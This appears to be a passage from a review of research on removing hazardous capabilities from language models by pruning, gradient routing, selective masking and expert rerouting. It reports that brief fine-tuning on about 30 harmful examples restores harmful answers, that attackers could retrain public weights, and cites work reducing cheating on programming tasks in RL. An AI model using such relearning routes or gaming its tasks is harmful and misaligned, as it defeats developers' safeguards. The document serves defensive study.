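To test whether B-TAP would find a removable set of weights for any ability, Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual recall. They had each model answer 1,000 TriviaQA questions, found the weights that most supported those answers, spared the weights needed for benign tasks, and tried many values of $p$ and $q$.

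The researchers found no separable set of weights for factual accuracy. As pruning lowered factual accuracy in all three models, their ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, although the two abilities have little to do with each other. When pruning targeted harmful answers instead, those answers could fall steeply while factual accuracy barely changed.

This control is more informative than the main result for predicting whether developers can remove hazardous knowledge. The researchers used the same method and models but targeted a body of knowledge instead of a kind of answer. Factual recall is broad, as a language is, but they could not damage it selectively, so success with one target is evidently a poor guide to success with another.

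The control has limits too. TriviaQA covers many subjects, and a narrower one such as virology might be easier to separate than facts in general. Answering its questions also requires the model to understand a question and produce an answer, so some of the weights B-TAP found may support those general skills. Orgad and colleagues suggest that factual recall relies on basic language circuits that many abilities share. A closer test would use virology as the forget set and the rest of biology as the retain set. Chen and colleagues found that school subjects share about 41% of their neurons, which gives some reason to expect that virology would be hard to separate from the rest of biology. But neurons can be shared even when their individual connections are not, and another method might separate the two better.

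### How training makes harmful answers separable

Harmful answers are easier to separate from other abilities in some models than in others. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then usually give it alignment training, which teaches it to behave as they intend and to refuse dangerous requests. Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training by measuring how much pruning could reduce harmful answers before TriviaQA accuracy dropped by more than 0.05. The reduction was 92.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but 47.5% for its pretrained base model.

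Part of the 92.2% reduction comes from extra refusals, since pruning raised the aligned Llama's refusal rate in this test from 35% to 59%. The researchers therefore repeated the test on instruction-trained models with refusals disabled. The reduction for Llama was still 82.3%, which suggests that pruning also damaged its ability to produce the answers.

The separation develops during training in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage. The table gives the largest reduction in harmful answers within the same limit on lost accuracy.

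| Latest stage of training | Refusals possible | Refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37.1% | – |
| Mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| Long-context training | 70.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. After this stage, pruning worked well only if the model could refuse, so it was mostly strengthening refusals. Pruning also worked with refusals disabled after preference optimization, which trains the model to favour one answer over another. When the researchers allowed accuracy to fall by up to 0.10, pruning with refusals disabled reduced harmful answers by 94.1% after preference optimization and 95.6% after reinforcement learning, but only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

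Learning to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough. Mistral-7B-Instruct had no explicit safety training, and pruning reduced its harmful answers by only 12.2% when its refusals were disabled. The pattern is less clear in the Qwen models, where pruning reduced harmful answers by 93.5% in the pretrained 14B model and by 96.3% in its aligned version. But the pretrained model already refused 48% of requests, so Orgad and colleagues suspect that its training data included examples of refusals.

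This is good evidence that alignment training contributes to the separation, but it isn't proof, because OLMo's stages always come in the same order and each also adds other kinds of training. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled experiment is needed to identify the cause. One such experiment would run preference optimization twice from the same checkpoint, once with the safety examples and once without, and compare the results.

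Model size also seems to matter. Among the aligned Qwen models, the researchers could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5B parameters, and at 7B they could do so only with a significant loss of general ability. The 14B and 32B models gave the best results. The evidence that the trend continues beyond 14B is weaker, because the pruned 32B model gave more harmful answers than the pruned 14B model on the separate set of requests.

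Kojima and colleagues found language neurons in models that had only been pretrained, so languages become distinct without alignment training, presumably because Spanish and English text look so different. Harmful and harmless answers may become distinct mainly when training rewards one and discourages the other. If so, the separation depends partly on how developers train models, which is encouraging for those developers. But it gives little reason to expect the same separation for a dangerous subject, because a model can learn to refuse certain requests without storing the underlying science separately.

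### Damage to neighbouring answers

To check whether pruning also affected harmless requests related to the harmful ones, Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models for ordinary financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share of questions it answered at length fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of the questions, but the 14B model began with an apology 73.0% of the time and the 32B model 45.9% of the time, which neither had done before pruning.

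This resembles the damage to virology in Li and colleagues' experiments and to related languages in Tang and colleagues', since the harm spreads to whatever is closest to the target. But closeness means something different here. A harmless question about investing is close to a harmful one because it looks like something the model has learned to refuse. Llama's weights probably still contained the answers to most of the questions it declined.

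Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used the same method, B-TAP, to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false claims. Deleting just 1,000 weights from each of two models reduced sycophancy, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, while performance on unrelated tasks stayed close to the original.

But the models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, including when the model was wrong and the source was right. When Shapira and colleagues searched separately for the weights behind this useful updating, about a third of the 1,000 weights selected had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the weights for the two behaviours are clearly different but overlap substantially.

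Orgad is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication. It is useful mainly as a warning. The target behaviour dropped sharply and benchmark scores stayed stable, which is the usual evidence for separability. But the model also lost a valuable neighbouring ability, and the researchers found this only because they tested for it. B-TAP can preserve only abilities represented in the retain set, and the researchers' set had no examples of the model accepting a correction. For a developer pruning harmful answers about biology, the corresponding test would be whether the model still helps with legitimate work on dangerous organisms.

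### Producing a harmful answer and knowing how

A pruned model could still contain the knowledge needed for harmful answers, even if it no longer produces them.

Further training gives the best evidence that much of this knowledge remains. Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on just 30 harmful requests and answers, which largely restored their ability to give harmful answers on other topics. Thirty examples contain very little information, so most of the knowledge in those answers must already have been in the models. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, whose training data excluded most of the hazardous text, resisted training on about 300 million tokens of it. The gap is very large, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the attacks and targets were different.

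The recovery was incomplete. A second language model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with harmful aims, on a scale from 1 to 10. After the same training, the unpruned models' answers had a median score of 9, while the pruned models gave more answers that scored 4 or less than the unpruned models did. Some of these had the format of a harmful answer but no usable content. Pruning may have destroyed some of the detail, or the training may have been too brief to restore access to it.

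The pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, the quality of Llama's explanations fell only from 4.6 to about 4.2, though the 14B Qwen model's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The tests behind these ratings bypassed the models' refusals, because the pruned models otherwise refused almost every request for an explanation. They were also worse at judging whether a request was harmful, with Llama wrongly labelling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

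Orgad and colleagues take this as evidence that producing harmful content and understanding it are separate abilities. That seems right, but it is limited evidence about hazardous knowledge. Explaining why malware is dangerous takes far less expertise than writing it, so a model could lose all its technical skill and still explain the risks well.

Pruning the weights behind harmful answers may resemble switching off language neurons. With its Chinese neurons off, Tang and colleagues' model wrote garbled Chinese but still answered as a climber on Everest. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models answered harmful requests with refusals or gibberish but seem to have kept much of what they knew. In both cases, the deletion may have damaged a form of output while leaving most of the content behind it intact. Neither group tested this comparison, which draws on separate experiments with different models.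 The two deletions also work differently, since language neurons cluster in certain layers, unlike the weights behind harmful answers.

If this interpretation is right, what was pruned is more like a language than hazardous knowledge is, and the pruning results have the same weakness as the language results as evidence that hazardous capabilities can be removed. A simple test would give the pruned models the multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity that Li and colleagues used for unlearning. Each question requires only a single letter as an answer and gives the model little to refuse. If pruning affects only the production of harmful answers, the scores should hardly change, and someone could still get hazardous knowledge from the model by asking questions that don't look like harmful requests.

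## Separating a capability during training

Ablation, unlearning and pruning all start with a finished model, so they depend on how the model happened to store what it learned. A developer who trains a new model can instead decide in advance where a capability will go, and so doesn't have to search for it later. Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing as a way to do this. They note that models pruned of a concept can relearn it very quickly, and suggest that this may be because it is so hard to identify the exact part of a trained network that performs a task.

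### Choosing where a model learns

Training changes each weight $W$ in small steps that reduce the loss on the current text $x$. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each step by a number that depends on the text:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,m_W(x)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $m_W(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ is allowed to change weight $W$ and 0 if it is not. A developer could set $m_W(x)$ to 0 for virology text on all weights except those of a few reserved neurons. Virology text could then change only those neurons, so deleting them should remove what the model learned from it.

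This still requires labels, and a developer with perfect labels could leave virology out of the training data. The case for gradient routing therefore depends largely on how well it works when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to the model, routed selected words from the labeled forest stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training.

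Gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did when some forest stories were unlabeled, but the model also got worse at the stories it was supposed to keep. Filtering made the capability hardest to restore by retraining when every forest story was labeled. In that case, gradient routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage to the model.

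They attribute the advantage when labels are missing to a process they call absorption. Labeled text makes the reserved neurons useful for a subject, so they also become active on unlabeled text about it. This activity reduces the model's errors on that text, which leaves less for other neurons to learn. In a larger model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

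They also tested something closer to a real hazard by routing 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA", "cell" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology papers that accompany the WMDP benchmark and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not selective.

The difference appeared only after a short repair on web text and brief retraining on two of the biology papers. The remaining increase was 0.18 on the biology papers and 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the biology figure only to 0.17, so the neurons had evidently learned more than the listed words. But "cell" and "DNA" are used throughout biology, and the comparison was with general web text, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether virology can be separated from neighbouring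 fields.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for the capability they want to remove. The 64 neurons were about 3% of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons per layer in their Spanish experiment and about 1.6% of the 4,096 in their biology experiment. They divide the training text into three groups and treat each differently.

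| Training text | Reserved parameters during reading | Reserved parameters learn | Other parameters learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | On | Yes | No |
| Labeled retain | Off | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | On | Yes | Yes |

The rule for forget text keeps labeled Spanish or biology out of the rest of the network. The rule for retain text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters, so that deleting them later does less damage. The network trains normally on unlabeled text, and only absorption can keep any forget material in that text from spreading. When training ends, Shilov and colleagues set all the reserved parameters to zero.

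Cloud and colleagues' version blocked the learning signal at the activations of chosen neurons, which also changed the updates to other parameters that depended on that signal. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and discard those for protected parameters just before the update. The change matters a lot. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the earlier version finished with about the same loss that a model trained on filtered data reached after 20% of its training.

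### Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove a language from one model and a subject from another.

| | Spanish | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 64 million parameters | 254 million parameters |
| Training text | English children's stories and Spanish translations | English Wikipedia |
| Forget share of tokens | About 61% | 3.7% |
| Source of labels | Known exactly, then hidden at random | Automatic topic classifier |
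| Main comparison | Filters that miss a known share of Spanish | Filters that remove biology, with or without related subjects |

The biology labels are much rougher. The classifier scores each article on many topics, and Shilov and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring topic. An article about an infection might be labeled medicine even though it explains a lot of biology, which the model could then learn anywhere in the network.

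The vocabulary also differs between the two experiments. Many tokens in the Spanish stories never appeared in the English ones, so the researchers let both languages update the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The embeddings stay in the model after the deletion. Biology articles use mostly the same words as the rest of Wikipedia, and in the biology experiment, text labeled as biology could not change the embeddings.

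With 1% of the Spanish text unlabeled, the method left the model with almost as little Spanish as if it had never seen any. The model's final English was about as good as that of a model trained with a 99% effective filter after 80% of training. But the experiment included no Portuguese or French, so it could not measure damage to related languages, the main weakness of language ablation.

The biology experiment does include neighbours. To express how much a model lost, it helps to ask how much ordinary training would have produced the same loss. Roland and colleagues call this the compute ratio:

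$$\text{CR}=\frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_0)}.$$

In this formula, $L(s)$ is the loss of an ordinary model after $s$ steps of training, $\ell_0$ is its final loss, and $\ell$ is the loss of the altered model. The inverse $L^{-1}$ converts a loss back into a number of steps. If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and the altered model's loss on chemistry matches the ordinary model's at step 6,000, the compute ratio for chemistry is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the altered model's loss equals the ordinary model's final loss.

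Shilov and colleagues use fully trained models of four sizes to estimate the shortfall from 1, which they report as a percentage. The table converts these percentages to ratios. The weak filter removes only articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also removes those labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

| Test text | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
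| Biology | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| General knowledge | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge because they spent the freed training time on more general text. Masking lowered the score by only about 5% on general knowledge but by 38% on related subjects. Tang and colleagues also damaged related abilities when they switched off Spanish neurons, as did Li and colleagues when they unlearned hazardous biology. The problem remains when the developer chooses the location in advance.

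Some of this damage may be unavoidable, since even the weak filter lost 7% on related subjects. Shilov and colleagues correctly stress that masking removes more biology than either filter at any given loss on the related subjects, and they found a similar advantage when they removed articles on the military and warfare instead. But a developer who would accept a biology ratio of 0.05 could use the weak filter and keep much more medicine and chemistry.

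The model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute ratio of 0.15. Most of what looks like removal in the main result is therefore biology that the model never learned well, presumably because too few parameters were reserved for it. This is fine if nobody needs the biology, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that a capability can be localized and then removed.

In an additional run that is more convincing on this point, Shilov and colleagues reserved 256 neurons per layer instead of 64 and let biology text update the embeddings and the outgoing weights of the feed-forward layers. The model reached 0.70 on biology before the deletion and fell to 0.12 after. It had learned a fair amount of biology and the deletion removed most of it, though filtering still removed more.

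### How much unlabeled text leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption most directly with Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, or 144 million tokens, and recorded the model's loss on Spanish after deleting the reserved parameters. They also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus various small amounts of Spanish. An ordinary model needed about 965,000 Spanish tokens to reach the same loss. The leakage is the ratio of the two:

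$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0067.$$

Leakage was 0.7%, meaning that the unlabeled Spanish improved the rest of the network only as much as 0.7% of that text would have in ordinary training. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because any Spanish the filter misses trains the whole model. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It was lower in larger models, although the largest was still tiny by current standards.

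These leakage figures may be somewhat too low. The researchers measured them without their usual correction for extremely low token probabilities, which could have inflated the loss on Spanish and made the model seem to have learned less Spanish than it had. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which absorption may handle worst.

They report no leakage figure for biology. It would be hard to calculate, because the denominator is the amount of unlabeled forget text, and nobody knows how much biology there is in Wikipedia's articles on medicine or farming. The best evidence for absorption therefore comes from Spanish, the target that is easiest to recognize. Almost any Spanish sentence will activate neurons that have specialized in Spanish. A passage about viral proteins in a medical article may activate the reserved neurons, but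 it will also activate neurons that the model needs for medicine, and training on the passage will change both.

The 0.7% figure therefore can't be applied to virology. The masked model ended up slightly worse at biology than the strictly filtered one, even though it had trained on all the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter removed. This gives some indirect evidence that the reserved parameters absorbed part of the biology in those articles, but it doesn't show how much of it the rest of the network learned.

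### How quickly biology comes back

Shilov and colleagues ran the relearning test on the biology models. They trained each one further on an even mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
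| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |

Relearning undid RMU seven times faster than it undid masking. The masked model relearned biology as slowly as the model trained on strictly filtered data, even though its own training data included labeled biology throughout. None of the language ablation studies has a comparable result.

The masked model may have been slower to learn simply because it was a worse model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to learn as the weakly filtered one. But its biology loss fell faster at the start, which the researchers take to mean that some of the biology had been removed only superficially.

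The filtered models are the baseline for judging a step count, but an imperfect one, because they also saw some biology in articles that the classifier had labeled as other subjects.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them. One of their datasets contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, and knowing one date doesn't reveal another. They applied RMU and two other unlearning methods mainly to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 different ones. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the answers must still have been in the weights.

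The same test on a masked model would be more informative than step counts. It would require a larger model than Shilov and colleagues trained, because the model must be able to answer the questions in the first place.

### Four subjects in one model

Roland and colleagues took the idea further by separating several subjects in a single training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small networks beside each feed-forward layer. Their main model has 800 million parameters and a module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the usual feed-forward layer and $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, the output is

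$$\text{output}(h)=E_{\text{core}}(h)+\sum_{i=1}^{4}m_i\,E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches allow 16 combinations, so a company could give virologists the virology module and give everyone else only the core. Filtering would need a separate training run for each combination.

Virology text passes through both the core and the virology module. The module learns from all of it, but the core learns from only half of the batches, so the separation is deliberately incomplete. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the core could learn from the separated topics. Letting the core always learn from them, rather than never, raised the compute ratio from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics that were switched on and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics that were switched off. Developers can therefore partly choose how separate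 the subjects become, but stronger separation makes the modules less useful.

Filtered story models had an average ratio of 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because they had learned grammar and storytelling from other stories, which accounts for most of a small model's progress on any topic. A ratio that high therefore doesn't show that a model kept most of its knowledge of a removed topic. GRAM scored 0.77 on the same measure. After brief retraining, GRAM rose to 0.86 and the filtered models to 0.87, while a model unlearned after training rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

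The loss is clearer in the written samples. Roland and colleagues gave the story model an opening in which a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring outside. He found a small glowing alien in his yard when the module for alien encounters was on, but when it was off, the story was still coherent and he saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

In the 800-million-parameter model, GRAM performed about as well as filtering on the core text and on the four subjects, whether they were switched on or off. A simpler method, which trains the core without the four subjects and then adds a small adapter for each one, also performed about as well. When the labels are complete, gradient routing may not be necessary, since the developer can leave the subjects out of the core's training data.

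The methods' results diverged when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, this time in models with 400 million parameters. With all the modules off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. This is the closest thing to a leakage test for hazardous subjects, and the result is fairly encouraging, because three of the four subjects are dual-use sciences. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

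As with Spanish, the missing labels did not match a real classifier's blind spots. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did use a detector with systematic blind spots and still greatly reduced cheating on programming tasks, but they targeted a behaviour, not a body of knowledge.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratios on removed subjects fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. The researchers suggest that larger models gain more knowledge from specialist text that they could not get from other text, so withholding it makes a bigger difference. If so, scale may help to separate subjects. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, at 2 and 5 billion parameters, which they trained only once each.

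### Lisp and virology

In this experiment, Lisp is more like a natural language than virology is, because its text is easier to recognize. Its nested parentheses make it look quite unlike most other programming languages, and there is little doubt about which files contain it. Virology papers are written in the same scientific English as papers in other fields. If a capability can be separated during training only when its text looks distinctive, Lisp should be easier to separate than virology.

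Roland and colleagues gradually turned up each module's output from zero to full strength, one module at a time. In all four subjects, the compute ratio on the subject rose steadily to about 1 (about 0.98 for virology), and the score on core text hardly changed. So virology, like Lisp, could be switched on and off without disturbing the core, which is mild evidence that a subject can be separated even if its text doesn't look distinctive.

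These results don't establish that the two are equally separable. Roland and colleagues don't make that comparison, and they raised the sampling rate of Lisp by a factor of four but that of the other subjects by a factor of three. Full recovery with the module on shows only that the module works. The more important measure is how low performance on each subject falls with its module off, compared with the performance of a model that never saw the subject.

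The core score is also a weaker test for virology than for Lisp. About 15% of the core text was code in other programming languages, so if removing Lisp had damaged them badly, the core score would probably have changed noticeably. The virology papers came from Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical research, whereas the core text consisted of educational web pages, code and general papers from a repository that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. The virology module could therefore have absorbed a good deal of ordinary biomedicine, and switching the module off would still have barely changed the core score.

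A fairer experiment would add non-viral biomedical papers to the core and report the loss on them separately. Until someone runs it, the 0.62 that Shilov and colleagues found for medicine, chemistry and earth science is better evidence about neighbouring subjects. However, that figure comes from a smaller model and a broader target.

Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict when a module was turned off. In a sentence about herpes, the loss rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" and barely changed on grammatical words. In a sentence about cybersecurity, the affected words included "attack" and "instances", which are common in English. These were single sentences chosen as illustrations, but they suggest that the modules learned how a field uses ordinary words as well as its rare terms.

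All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, which both groups acknowledge may not reflect what the model can do. Predicting the next word of a virology paper is very different from planning an experiment. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation.

### What imposed separation says about ordinary models

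A developer who forces virology into a module during training learns very little about where an ordinary model stores it. In ordinary training, every document can change every weight, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this would produce a removable set of virology neurons. The experiments therefore give almost no support to the inference from language neurons, which concerns models already trained in the usual way.

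Absorption is a partial exception. When a model uses the reserved parameters for unlabeled text that wasn't directed to them, that text must share something useful to the network with the labeled examples. This suggests that a subject has some features of its own. But the labeled examples had already made those parameters specialize, and an ordinary model would not be trained this way.

The experiments make the inference from languages to hazardous capabilities less important. If a developer can give a capability its own parameters, it matters less whether the capability would have settled in one place naturally. Surface differences also matter less if absorption can make up for missing labels. Useful abilities must still work without the hazardous one, and Roland and colleagues accept that when the two overlap substantially, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

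### Moving knowledge after training

The main practical objection to these methods is that they require training from scratch, so they can't be applied to an existing model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to impose the separation in models that have already been trained. They work with mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers are divided into many small networks called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token.

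Jin and colleagues' method, REX, starts with a search much like the ones used for language neurons. For each expert, they measure how often the router chooses it for hazardous text and subtract how often the router chooses it for general text, because the experts chosen most often for hazardous text tend to be chosen often for all text. They copy the experts with the largest differences, weaken the originals, and continue training so that hazardous text changes only the copies and general text changes only the originals. Then they delete the copies. The search only has to find a good starting point, since most of the separation happens during training.

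In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3. This model is much larger than the ones trained from scratch, and the test measured hazardous knowledge instead of loss. But some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and in parts of the network that the training had not changed, so Jin and colleagues finished with a light application of RMU.

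After the model was trained on another 250 million tokens of ordinary data, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. The accuracy of a model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

This is a big improvement, but the test does not quite match the relearning that matters for a model whose weights are public. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer puts the removable experts back before this further training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge as it returns, and deletes them again before release. An attacker who downloads the public model would train it without those experts, and whatever the model relearned would stay in it.
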